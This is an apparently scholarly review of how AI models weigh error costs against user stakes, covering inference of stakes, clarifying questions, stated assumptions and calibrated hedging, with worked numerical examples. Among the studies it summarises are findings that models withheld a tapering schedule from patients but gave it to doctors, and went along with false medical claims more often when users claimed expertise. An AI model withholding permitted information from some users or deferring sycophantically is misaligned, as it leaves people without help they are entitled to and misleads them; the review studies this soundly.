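A model that considers the stakes should be less willing to write the protocol than the notes, and more likely to point out the error. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 complied less often at high stakes, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro showed little or no difference. All five pointed out the error about as often at high stakes as at low.

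The document's plausibility had a much clearer effect. In the high-stakes cases, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible. They seem to have responded more to their doubt about a document than to how serious a mistake would be, although the expected-cost rule requires weighing both.

Models sometimes become less cautious, when they should become more so, on seeing a clue that the user is about to act. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models business statistics that could not establish a cause, such as a 40% drop in report-writing time at a firm that had adopted AI while also improving its workflow. Depending on the model, 91.7% to 100% of replies named a specific problem with the causal claim when Okumura asked for an academic examination, but 6.7% to 18.3% did when he asked for advice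 to use at a management meeting.

Part of this difference comes from the wording, because the academic prompt asked outright for an examination of cause and effect. But the management replies also varied with the request. In the one scenario where the manager asked how to judge the matter, 34 of 40 replies raised a specific problem. In the other five, where the manager wanted a recommendation or a justification, one of 200 did. The models were able to identify the problems, since a one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationships led them to add a specific warning to between 71.4% and 100% of the replies that had lacked one. An assistant that infers stakes would have to give that warning unprompted when someone is about to act.

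### Stereotypes, false clues and privacy

An assistant that looks for clues may end up judging people by group. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) tested three models on conversations that contained stereotypical hints about the user, covering 13 demographic groups. All three inferred demographic traits from the hints, especially gender and race. For some groups, the inference persisted even after the user explicitly identified with a different group.

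Such cues can also change the answer. *MIRA* (2026) turned 60 low-risk medical questions into 4,320 prompts that varied the language, the writing style and signs of how well the user understood health information. The medical content stayed the same, but the replies differed in how much useful information they contained. So f in the formula may be 5% for one group of low-stakes users and 30% for another. The average could look acceptable while most of the needless non-answers went to people who write less fluently.

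An assistant can infer the stakes most safely from what the user is doing, rather than from who the user seems to be. A stated dose or a plan to take a medicine tonight is direct evidence of how harmful a mistake could be, while spelling and dialect are very weak evidence. The assistant can also use relevant personal facts that the user has mentioned, such as age or kidney disease when the question is about a drug.

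A user's professional role is harder to interpret. A doctor may be better able than a patient to catch a mistake, which lowers the stakes, but may also apply the answer to many patients, which raises them. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that a claimed role can make models less careful. In conversations of several turns, the odds that a model would go along with a false medical claim were 2.62 times as high when the user was presented as a physician rather than a layperson, and 2.19 times as high when the user was presented as a medical student. A model should not assume that an expert is right about everything.

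Some users will also give false clues on purpose. If enough patients falsely say they are revising for a quiz that m rises from 10% to 40%, the value in the two-group example drops from 0.285 to 0.114, which is still better than declining for everyone.

Inferring the stakes from earlier conversations raises more serious privacy concerns than inferring them from the current one. An assistant that remembers a question about kidney disease could be more cautious with a later question about painkillers, and this might prevent serious harm. But the user may have asked about the disease on behalf of a relative, or may not want it to come up again on a shared screen. Using only the current conversation avoids most of these problems, but the assistant will miss more users for whom a mistake would be serious.

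### Hidden paternalism and the chance to correct it

Inference can also lead an assistant to withhold information from users who seem less able to handle it. Gringras compared replies to 22 scenarios, each written once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's consultation. When a psychiatrist asked about a patient with ten days of alprazolam left, Claude Opus 4.6 supplied a tapering schedule in all five graded replies. When the patient asked, none of the five replies included a schedule, although the model did warn about stopping suddenly and suggest ways to get a temporary prescription.

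Across five models, answers to the patient versions of the prompts scored 0.38 points worse than answers to the doctor versions on a scale from 0 to 4 that measures harm from missing information. The gap was 0.22 with a second model as judge, and 0.16 and 0.07 with two others, though the margins of error for those last two results include zero. The paired prompts also differ in style and in some clinical details, so the asker's apparent identity explains only part of the gap. The withholding probably comes more from caution about dangerous content than from uncertainty. Still, an assistant that adjusts its error tolerance to the user could produce the same pattern, and the patient would not know that a doctor had received more information. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) argues that withholding information based on a user's role raises concerns about people's access to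 knowledge.

A defender of inference can reply that the assistant should say what it has assumed. OpenAI's 2025 rules include a guideline to state assumptions, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. For the two medicines, the assistant might write: "I'm assuming this is for revision. They're probably safe together, but I'm not sure enough for you to rely on that if you're about to take them. In that case, I'd check with a pharmacist first." This answers the student's question while giving the patient a reason not to act on the answer. The assumption is also less likely to offend or reveal anything private because it is about the situation rather than the person.

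Suppose the assistant misreads 10% of each group, and stating its assumption leads half of the misread users to correct it or follow the advice meant for them. The effective error rate in each group falls to 5%, and the average value rises from 0.285 to 0.33. Stating the assumption matters most when the assistant assumes the stakes are low, because a patient mistaken for a student has no other sign that something is wrong. The assistant should therefore state its assumption even when it seems safe, although this gives every student one more sentence to read.

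This reply works only if the assistant acts on the correction. *Reading Between the Prompts* gives some reason to doubt that it will, because it found that some inferences persist after a user states otherwise, although it studied demographic traits rather than stakes. A developer could test this directly by having users correct the assumption partway through a conversation and checking whether the assistant's threshold changes.

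## The case for asking the user

Stating an assumption works only if the user notices when it is wrong. An assistant can instead ask before it answers. For the two medicines, it might ask, "Are you about to take these together, or is this for something else?" The student and the patient can each reply in a few words, and the assistant does not have to guess.

The main argument for asking is that users usually know what they are going to do with an answer. For example, a user who asks whether two medicines are safe together knows whether they are about to take them. The assistant has a fair idea of the pharmacology but lacks this information, which it can get by asking one question.

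Asking also avoids some of the problems with inference. Everyone who types the same words gets the same question, regardless of their spelling or age. The conversation records the user's reply, so an auditor can check whether the assistant was suitably cautious given that reply. A question can also bring out personal facts missing from the first message, which can make advice safer for vulnerable users, as Kempermann and colleagues found.

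### When a question is worth asking

Reading a question and typing a reply takes effort. Let k be the cost of this to the user, in the same units as L, so that k = 0.1 means a tenth of what a correct answer is worth. Let V be the expected value of the assistant's best choice now, and V(y) the expected value of its best choice after the reply y. The value of information is

Σ P(y) × V(y) − V

where the sum runs over the possible replies and P(y) is the probability of each. The assistant should ask if the value of information is greater than k. It is never negative for an assistant that interprets replies correctly, because the assistant could always ignore the reply and choose as before. It is zero if no reply would change the choice.

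Take the two-group example again, with C = 0, and suppose that everyone replies truthfully.

| Confidence p | Best choice without asking | Value without asking | Value with a truthful reply | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Decline | 0 | 0.238 | 0.238 |
| 0.6 | Decline | 0 | 0.380 | 0.380 |
| 0.664 | Either | 0 | 0.471 | 0.471 |
| 0.8 | Answer | 0.405 | 0.665 | 0.260 |
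| 0.9 | Answer | 0.703 | 0.808 | 0.105 |
| 0.97 | Answer | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0 |

Asking the user is most useful when the assistant's confidence is 0.664, where answering everyone and declining for everyone are equally good. Between 0.33 and 0.664, the assistant would decline if it didn't ask, so asking lets it answer the students. Between 0.664 and 0.968, it would answer if it didn't ask, so asking lets it protect the patients by declining to answer them. Below 0.33 it should decline for both groups, and above 0.968 it should answer both, so the user's reply would make no difference.

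Being asked a question is a small loss to the user, k, which narrows this band. With k = 0.1, the assistant should ask only when its confidence is between about 0.40 and 0.90. With k = 0.2, the band is 0.47 to 0.84, and if k is more than 0.471, the assistant should never ask. The users who lose by being asked are not always the ones who benefit. At a confidence of 0.9 and k = 0.1, 95 users in every 100 lose 0.1 each by answering a question that doesn't help them, so that the other five can gain 2 each.

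The assistant can use clues in the conversation to decide whether to ask. At a confidence of 0.6, inferring the stakes with a 10% error rate in each group was worth 0.285, so asking everyone is better only if k is below 0.095. If the clue is as strong as in the previous section, the value of asking drops from 0.38 to 0.06 when a user mentions an exam, and to 0.19 when a user mentions a dose. An assistant that infers what it can and asks only when the clues leave real doubt gets most of the benefit while interrupting fewer people.

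Asking can help more when the penalty for declining is high. With C = 1, an assistant that does not ask should answer everyone at a confidence of 0.6, for an average loss of 0.19. After a truthful reply, it would answer the students and decline for the patients, for an average gain of 0.33, so the value of information is 0.52.

### Calculating the value of a question

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned this rule into a procedure that a language model can follow during a conversation.

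1. The model assigns a probability to each possibility, such as each of 15 diseases.
2. It works out the expected payoff of the best action it could take now.
3. It considers several closed questions. For each one, it predicts how the user would reply if each possibility were true, which gives the probability of every reply.
4. It re-estimates its probabilities after each simulated reply and works out what the best action would then be worth. The average over the replies, minus the payoff from step 2, is the value of information.
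5. It subtracts a fixed cost per question. If the best question still has a positive value, the model asks it and starts again with the real reply. Otherwise it acts.

The researchers tested the procedure with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains. The models had to guess one of 100 animals, diagnose one of 15 diseases, recommend a flight to someone whose past choices partly revealed their preferences, and shop online from an incomplete request. A correct animal guess earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis earned 10. The researchers compared the procedure with alternatives that included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

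In one run, the procedure asked more questions when more depended on the answer, unlike a 90% confidence threshold. In a low-stakes game of guessing an animal, the model stopped at the 17th question with the threshold and at the eighth with the procedure, and correctly guessed an alpaca both times. On a diagnosis, where the stakes were high, it reached the threshold after nine questions and gave a wrong answer, but with the procedure it continued to the 13th question and got the diagnosis right.

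On the combined animal and disease task, with a penalty of 0.01 per question, GPT-4.1 scored 14.14 with the procedure and 11.49 with the best confidence threshold. Always asking the maximum number of questions scored slightly higher, at 14.40, because the penalty was so small. At 0.05 per question, that strategy scored only 6.00, while the procedure scored 9.07. Dong and colleagues report that the procedure matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

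The procedure did worse when the penalty for asking questions was higher. With Gemini, it beat the best alternative by 1.36 points at a penalty of 0.05 but trailed by 0.90 at 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, when asking nothing would have scored 0, so it must have overestimated the value of its questions. Poor probability estimates may be the reason, since both models were less well calibrated on diagnoses than on animals.

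Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, developed a similar method, REVOIR, that also accounts for what the user might say after the assistant acts. They tested it on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44%, though it asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

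Another comparison used two versions of a test with ambiguous factual questions. In one version, the assistant's first answer ended the conversation, while in the other a simulated user could correct it. When corrections were possible, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and its total number of questions and corrections also fell. The total rose for the other methods compared.

If correcting the assistant takes no more effort than answering its question, and a wrong first attempt does no harm, acting first demands no more of the user than asking does, because the user has to step in only when the assistant is wrong. Neither condition holds for the patient. Someone who wanted the population of Georgia the country can see at once that an answer is about the US state, but a patient wrongly told that the tablets are safe cannot see the mistake and may have taken them before learning of it.

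### What a question costs beyond the time to reply

Both methods take as given how much a question burdens the user, but that depends on what else the user is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several AI agents that work for one person. Each agent can look for missing information itself, work on other parts of its task, or ask the person, who answers at most one question at a time, so each question may delay the others.

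One paper proves that when a person oversees several agents, no score calculated for each task separately can always identify which agent's question to answer first. In its example, task A is urgent, but its agent will probably find the missing information in old records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent will probably need help. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A's question first. If a third task arrives that certainly needs the person, B's question should come first, because A's agent will probably manage alone. A policy that estimated how much each pair of tasks would delay each other had average costs 18% to 31% lower than those of three standard rules for when to ask. A question that is a minor interruption in a chat may thus be a serious burden for someone overseeing ten agents, and the range of confidence levels at which asking is worthwhile would be narrower.

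Answering questions can also make users less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Some of the assistant's recommendations broke a requirement in the brief, for instance by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when it had to be in place within one. People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, while the others accepted 39%.

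Part of this gap may reflect a better fit, because the recommendations followed the preferences that people had just given, while the other group got preferences chosen at random. But the people who answered questions were also more likely to accept a faulty recommendation when a question had covered the part of the decision with the mistake (60%) than when the mistake was elsewhere (43%). Similarly, if the assistant asks a patient about taking the medicines, the patient may assume that the answer is safe to act on. If users act on 52% of wrong answers instead of 39%, the expected harm from each wrong answer rises by a third.

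### How people and models decide whether to ask

*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people weigh these considerations. In its first experiment, 125 participants read about situations such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. The bartender could list everything, list only the cocktails or only the soft drinks, or ask what the customer was in the mood for. Participants were more likely to choose asking when they did not know the customer's taste, but mainly when the full list was long. The experiment varied the effort of giving a complete answer but did not vary the harm a wrong answer would do.

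The second experiment, with 120 participants, varied how much harm a mistake would do. In each story, someone gave the participant an unclear instruction. A mistake meant opening the wrong kitchen cabinet in one story and breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer in another. Participants rated how likely they would be to ask, from 0 to 100. Greater harm raised the rating by about 4.5 points, while some uncertainty, compared with none, raised it by about 20. Adding further uncertainty made no clear difference. People do ask more when a mistake would do more harm, but the effect is small, and these were ratings of imagined situations.

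Tsvilodub and colleagues explain the choice of whether to ask with expected regret, which is how much worse the best available action is on average than the action one would take with full information. Expected regret equals the value of information for a question that settles everything relevant. In their model, the probability of asking rises smoothly with expected regret instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at a threshold. They fitted the model only to the first experiment, where it predicted the rate of questions well.

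Language models can misjudge the choice even when they know the exact penalty for a mistake. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026), three models released in 2025 built structures from blocks, following instructions from two speakers. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5 but always got a correct reply. A guess with probability p of being right earns 20p − 10 points on average and asking earns 5, so a model should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. One speaker left out a colour or a number only when the context made it obvious. With the other speaker, the obvious guess was wrong for 8 of 12 incomplete instructions.

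The best strategy is to guess with the reliable speaker and ask the unreliable one. In a separate test, the models reported less confidence with the unreliable speaker, but they did not use this to decide well when to ask. Some asked both speakers too often, and others guessed when they should have asked.

### Questions about intent and questions about stakes

All these studies specify the payoffs in advance or describe them to the participant. The questions in them are about what the user wants or what is true, such as which cabinet to open or where the pain is. The answers make the assistant more likely to be right, so they change p. An answer about the stakes would change the threshold and leave p the same.

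The work on intent therefore supports the method more than this use of it. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, a wrong guess scored zero for both animals and diseases (the error cost L was 0), so high stakes meant only a larger reward for being right. Their procedure could handle error costs and treat a user's stakes as one more unknown, but it would then need realistic estimates of how many users have high stakes and how they would reply.

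Direct tests of asking about stakes seem to be rare. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) came close in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. They wrote four cases that begin with a vague, harmless-sounding message and become more worrying. In one, a user writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped insulin, which can be an emergency. They ran each case on three models, with and without an instruction to start by asking the few questions most likely to change how urgent the problem seems.

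In 9 of 12 runs without the instruction, the models gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything. With the instruction, they never did. But it did not reliably lead them to ask about the decisive facts. In the vomiting case, only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply. Hua and colleagues also tested only four cases, and they measured what the models did, not whether real patients would have been better off. Urgency is also only part of the stakes, since a mistake about a mild symptom can still be serious for someone with another illness.

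A model may not use the user's reply well. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three models invented medical cases in which they could diagnose, ask for one more fact or hand over to a clinician. In 137 of 200 instances, the models did not all make the same choice from the same evidence. One of them, Qwen, asked for more in half of the instances where it already had everything. Qwen gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after receiving a fact it had chosen and 57% of the time after a random fact, but that difference is uncertain, and any gain in correct diagnoses was even less clear. An assistant that learns the stakes could similarly confuse being willing to answer with being right. If it learns that a question is for a quiz, it should become more willing to answer but no more confident in the answer.

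### How to word the question

Users cannot be expected to state what a mistake would cost them, and "How high are the stakes?" is not much easier to answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies software tasks, describes the general difficulty: people can easily answer "Can you provide more details?" but their reply gives little guidance, and they may be unable to answer a very technical question. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey, cites evidence from a web search engine that users are more likely to engage with specific questions.

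The best question is probably a concrete one about what the user is going to do, such as "Are you about to take these?" It should not suggest its own answer, as "This is just for revision, right?" does, because a user in a hurry could simply agree. A brief reason, such as "I'd be more careful if you are", may make the question feel less intrusive. Users should be free to skip the question, in which case the assistant does what it would have done without asking.

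Sometimes the assistant also needs to know what happens if it declines. The parent of the sick child from the first section faces high stakes but is still better off with an answer at a confidence of 0.6, because going without one would be so harmful. If that parent says only that the child is about to take the medicine, the assistant will treat them as an ordinary high-stakes user and decline. Asking "Is there a pharmacist you could call tonight?" would prevent this.

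### Users who misjudge or misstate their stakes

The case for asking depends on users knowing what is at stake for them, and some do not. The user with diabetes who thinks they have food poisoning might honestly say that it is nothing serious. Hua and colleagues cite a test of ChatGPT Health in which relatives or friends played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this made the system much more likely to change its advice, mostly towards less urgent care.

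Before subtracting k, the value of asking is 0.38(1 − f) − 0.57m, the same formula as in the previous section. Here m is the share of high-stakes users who give a low-stakes reply, and f is the share of low-stakes users who give a high-stakes reply. If 20% of patients understate their stakes, the value falls from 0.38 to 0.27. If 20% of students overstate theirs, it falls only to 0.30. There are 19 times as many students as patients, but each student's error does far less harm.

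Users who deliberately misstate their stakes will mostly understate them, which is the more dangerous error, since students gain nothing by overstating theirs. The assistant should therefore treat a low-stakes reply as strong evidence but not as proof. If 20% of patients and all students say they are revising, the right threshold for people who say so is 0.45, not 0.33.

Asking users for facts is safer than asking them to judge how serious a problem is, because a user who does not realise it is serious can still say how old they are, what other medicines they take and when the symptoms began. These facts can also show whether the textbook answer applies, so one reply may improve the estimates of both p and L. But each extra question adds to the burden on the user, and health details are more sensitive than a statement that the user is revising.

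### Answering and asking at the same time

The assistant can also give a provisional answer together with its question. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes a rule from OpenAI's Model Spec that tends to favor this approach. Under the rule, the model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. It should usually try to help and say what further information would improve the answer, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm or the request is too unclear or difficult to attempt.

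Answering first and asking afterwards suits the student, who gets an answer at once and need not reply. But a patient may read the first few lines and stop. Hua and colleagues describe a reply from ChatGPT to the message about food poisoning. It began with common symptoms and advice on fluids and bland food, and asked about major medical conditions only at the end, by which point someone in pain might well have closed the chat.

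In the two-group example, at a confidence of 0.6, asking first is worth 0.38 − k. Suppose a provisional answer avoids the penalty k, but a share s of patients act on it without reading further, so that it is worth 0.38 − 0.57s. With k = 0.1, the provisional answer is better if fewer than about 18% of patients stop reading early. This threshold is higher near the top of the band, where the answer is very likely right.

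When an assistant gives a guess and asks a question in the same reply, the order of the sentences probably matters a great deal. If a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, the assistant could reply, "If you're about to take these, check with a pharmacist first. If it's for revision, my best guess is that they're safe together. Which is it?" This puts the warning where a hurried patient will see it, and a student has to read only one extra sentence.

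## The case for stating the uncertainty and letting the user decide

Instead of asking about the stakes and waiting for a reply, an assistant could give its best guess with a probability and let the user decide. Suppose it says that two medicines are probably safe together and puts the chance that it is right at 60%. The student, whose threshold is 33%, writes down "safe". The patient, who needs 97%, calls a pharmacist. Both can use the same answer without the assistant knowing which of them asked.

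If everyone uses the number this way, users do as well as they would with an assistant that asks about the stakes and always gets a truthful reply, without having to answer a question. The user's own threshold depends on C, the loss from going without an answer, as well as L. The parent of the sick child, who has no pharmacist to call, can decide that 60% is enough.

If the assistant states its uncertainty and lets the user decide, users don't have to reveal a health problem to get a suitable reply, and they gain nothing by lying about one. Everyone who types the same words gets the same answer. An auditor can check the assistant by comparing its stated probabilities with how often it was right.

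Declining also withholds many correct answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that got 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce the error rate to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers, because right and wrong answers often had similar confidence. Even with confidence estimates as good as the top of the usual range in published work, it had to withhold about 28%. A model that hedges can still offer these answers, and Yona and colleagues treat a suitably hedged mistake as a hypothesis for the user to consider.

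### Rudner, Jeffrey and the cost of error in science

Philosophers of science had much the same argument in the 1950s. Richard Rudner (1953) pointed out in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never proves a hypothesis with certainty, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, accepting that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient requires far more confidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner concluded that scientists have to make value judgments as part of their work.

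Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities, and the people who act on them can judge how bad a mistake would be. One hypothesis may bear on many decisions. For example, a batch of polio vaccine might be meant for children or for animals, and no single level of confidence is right for both. An assistant that answers the question about two medicines without a hedge is in the same position as Rudner's scientist, and Jeffrey would advise it to report the 60%.

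Rudner had anticipated this argument. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.6 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.6, and must have judged the evidence for that figure good enough. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that being fairly confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's own confidence. That seems right about a person's state of mind, but less convincing about a number an assistant gives someone else to use.

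The developer has to decide how the assistant will produce the number and how much effort to spend on it. One common method is to ask the model the same question ten times and count how many answers agree. This gives only multiples of 10%, which is precise enough for most quiz questions but cannot distinguish 95% from 98%, and the patient should act only at 98%. Under Jeffrey's proposal, the developer doesn't need to know how much a mistake would harm each user, but still needs some idea of how high the stakes can get to decide how precise the number must be.

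### Forecasts for an unknown user

Computer scientists have since worked out what properties a forecast needs to be useful to people when the forecaster does not know how much a mistake would harm them. The assistant's forecast is the probability that its answer is right, and the user decides whether to act on it.

In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) imagine a forecaster who announces a chance of rain every day. An agent trusts the forecast and takes the action that would be best if it were correct. The agent's regret is how much more the agent would have earned if the forecaster had announced the overall frequency of rain every day. The U-calibration error is the largest regret of any agent whose payoffs stay within fixed bounds. If this error grows more slowly than the number of forecasts, the regret per forecast shrinks towards zero for every such agent.

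Doing well on one scoring rule does not guarantee low regret for every agent. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that some agents can have high regret even when the forecaster has a good Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). A calibrated forecaster gives every agent low regret, but calibration is stricter than necessary. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the worst regret among agents with a single threshold, such as the student and the patient, is at least half of the worst regret among all agents. If regret is low at every threshold, it is therefore fairly low for more complicated decisions too.

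But the forecaster only has to beat a constant forecast, which is easy. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, describe a forecaster who says 75% whenever the event is going to happen and 25% whenever it is not. The U-calibration error is zero, because no agent would do better with a constant 50%. Yet a patient who will act only at 97% confidence or higher would never act on such an assistant's answers, even though every answer it marked 75% was right.

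Hu and Wu propose a stricter measure, the calibration decision loss, which is the most any user could gain if the forecaster replaced each stated probability with the true frequency of the outcomes given that probability. In one of their examples, half of the forecasts are 40% and half are 60%, but the true frequencies are 20% and 80%. If the forecasts are an assistant's stated chances of being right, and C is 0, its users lose the following amounts.

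| User | Threshold | Acts on answers marked | Should act on answers marked | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student (L = 0.5) | 0.33 | 40% and 60% | 60% | 0.10 |
| L = 1 | 0.50 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| L = 3 | 0.75 | neither | 60% | 0.10 |
| Patient (L = 30) | 0.97 | neither | neither | 0 |

The usual calibration error, which averages the gap between stated and true frequencies, is 20 percentage points for every user. The loss depends on whether the user's threshold lies between the stated and true frequencies. In the user's own units, it also depends on the stakes, because Hu and Wu rescale every user's payoffs to a range of length 1. A maximum loss of 0.01 on that scale is 0.015 in the student's units and 0.31 in the patient's.

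Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* that no finite number of test questions is enough to measure this loss in general, because every distinct stated probability might need its own correction. Measurement becomes practical if the corrections must preserve order, so that a higher stated probability never ends up below a lower one. An assistant that used only a few fixed levels, such as multiples of 10%, would also avoid the problem.

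Gopalan and colleagues also show that some standard ways of recalibrating forecasts come close to the best order-preserving correction for every user at once, which is a form of omniprediction. An omnipredictor is a single predictor that serves each user almost as well as the best rule a developer who knew that user's costs could have picked from some reference set. The guarantee is therefore weak for a user if no rule in the set serves that user well.

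Researchers can build omnipredictors from predictors that are calibrated within many overlapping groups as well as overall. Calibration within groups matters when people with more to lose are also harder to answer correctly. Suppose an assistant is right 98% of the time overall when it states 98% confidence, but only 90% of the time when the user is about to combine two medicines. If a patient gains 1 by acting on a right answer and loses 30 by acting on a wrong one, a patient who trusts the stated figure expects to gain 0.38 by acting but loses 2.1 on average. To avoid this, the assistant would have to recognise such users from the conversation, so it can't always ignore clues to a user's stakes.

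These results all assume that users believe the number and choose the best action given their own stakes. Few patients would work out that they need 97% confidence before acting. A patient who acts at 90% loses 2.1 on average, even if the assistant is perfectly calibrated.

### Scoring confidence at every threshold

An assistant that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence has no error on either U-calibration or the calibration decision loss. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score called EURO ("expected utility renormalized by the oracle"), designed to penalise such an assistant.

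EURO starts from two quantities, the gain from trusting a correct answer and the gain from not trusting a wrong one. In the notation used here they are 1 + C and L − C. The second divided by their sum is (L − C)/(1 + L), which is the confidence threshold, t. For a given threshold,

EURO(t) = [(1 − t) × right answers trusted + t × wrong answers not trusted] / [(1 − t) × all right answers + t × all wrong answers]

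The score is 1 for an oracle that accepts exactly the right answers and 0 for an estimator that accepts exactly the wrong ones. Averaging the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives a single figure. Subramani and colleagues compare several estimators on a model that is right half the time.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Average EURO |
|---|---|---|
| 100% if right, 0% if wrong | 0 | 1.00 |
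| 75% if right, 25% if wrong | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.75 |

The second estimator is far more useful than the third, although its calibration error is much higher. It perfectly serves every user whose threshold is between 0.25 and 0.75.

Subramani and colleagues broke the score down by threshold for six language models and found large differences. They first used the probability each model assigned to its own output as the confidence estimate. On multiple-choice exam questions, this estimate scored 0.90 for thresholds below a third and 0.54 for thresholds above two thirds, so it would have suited the student much better than the patient. On tasks that required calling software tools, it scored 0.28 for the low thresholds and 0.80 for the high ones. A small classifier trained on the models' activations raised the high-threshold exam score from 0.54 to 0.80 and the low-threshold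 tool score from 0.28 to 0.90.

Averaging over all thresholds gives each one the same weight and treats the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer as equal for every user. A developer who knows roughly who the users are could instead weight each threshold by the number of users who have it and by 1 + L, the size of that difference for them.

### What a hedge has to achieve

The formula for misread stakes also applies to hedging. At a confidence of 0.6, the average value of hedging is 0.38(1 − f) − 0.57m, where f is now the share of low-stakes users who discard the hedged answer and m is the share of high-stakes users who act on it anyway. If no low-stakes users discard the answer, hedging beats declining as long as fewer than two thirds of high-stakes users act on it.

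This margin depends on the two groups reacting differently to the hedge. Hedging beats declining only if low-stakes users act on the answer more than 1.5 times as often as high-stakes users do. If half of each group acts on it, the average value is −0.095. At a confidence of 0.8, where a plain answer to everyone is worth 0.405, a hedge that puts off half of each group is worth half as much. In both cases, a hedge is useful only if it puts off patients more than students.

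### How people respond to hedges

Most experiments on hedging measure how much it changes reliance on average. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, along with the opening words of an AI's answer. They chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Each person did half of the task in English.

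People relied on answers with emphatic phrases such as "It's definitely" 65% of the time on average (55% in French, 62% in German, 66% in English and 79% in Japanese). They relied less on hedged answers, though hedging reduced reliance less in Japanese than in English. They tended to rely on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones, so leaving out a hedge tends to make users rely on an answer more.

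A 65% reliance rate is not excessive in itself. GPT-4o's emphatic answers to a separate set of exam questions were right about 85% of the time. If the alternative is no answer, that is accurate enough for anyone who would be harmed by a wrong answer less than about 5.6 times as much as they would benefit from a right one. Rathi and colleagues multiplied the error rate by the reliance rate to estimate how often people would rely on a wrong emphatic answer, and got 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these error rates are out of date, but the differences in how people read hedges may last longer.

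In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared three earlier models' confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations. In a UC Irvine announcement (2025), Steyvers calls the difference between what the models know and what people think the models know the calibration gap. People were also worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones, a difference called the discrimination gap. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers chose explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence. Readers can therefore make some use of an informative hedge.

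Newer work suggests that the effect of hedging depends heavily on which answers are hedged. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an AI system over a series of turns and could accept or reject its proposals. When the researchers hedged every incorrect turn and no others, acceptance of incorrect turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns barely changed. A real assistant has to decide when to hedge without knowing which of its answers are wrong. When the system did this, 69% of its hedges fell on errors. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% on the errors it hedged and from 87% to 49% on the correct turns it hedged by mistake. The differences between the self-hedging system and the one without hedges were not statistically significant, but they give no sign that people could tell a needless hedge from a justified one.

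More detail about the uncertainty does not always help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of displaying doubt. Marking it on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at spotting errors. Marking it on the relations between statements led them to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. The patient's hedge is meant to prompt a call to the pharmacist, so a display that reduces checking would defeat its purpose.

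None of these comparisons varied what the person stood to lose. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) varied the stakes but did not include hedges. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films and could always decline. The AI advice was almost always wrong by design. In the third experiment, participants without advice declined 32% of the time when nothing was at stake and 41% when a right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents. With advice available, the rates were 2% and 8%.

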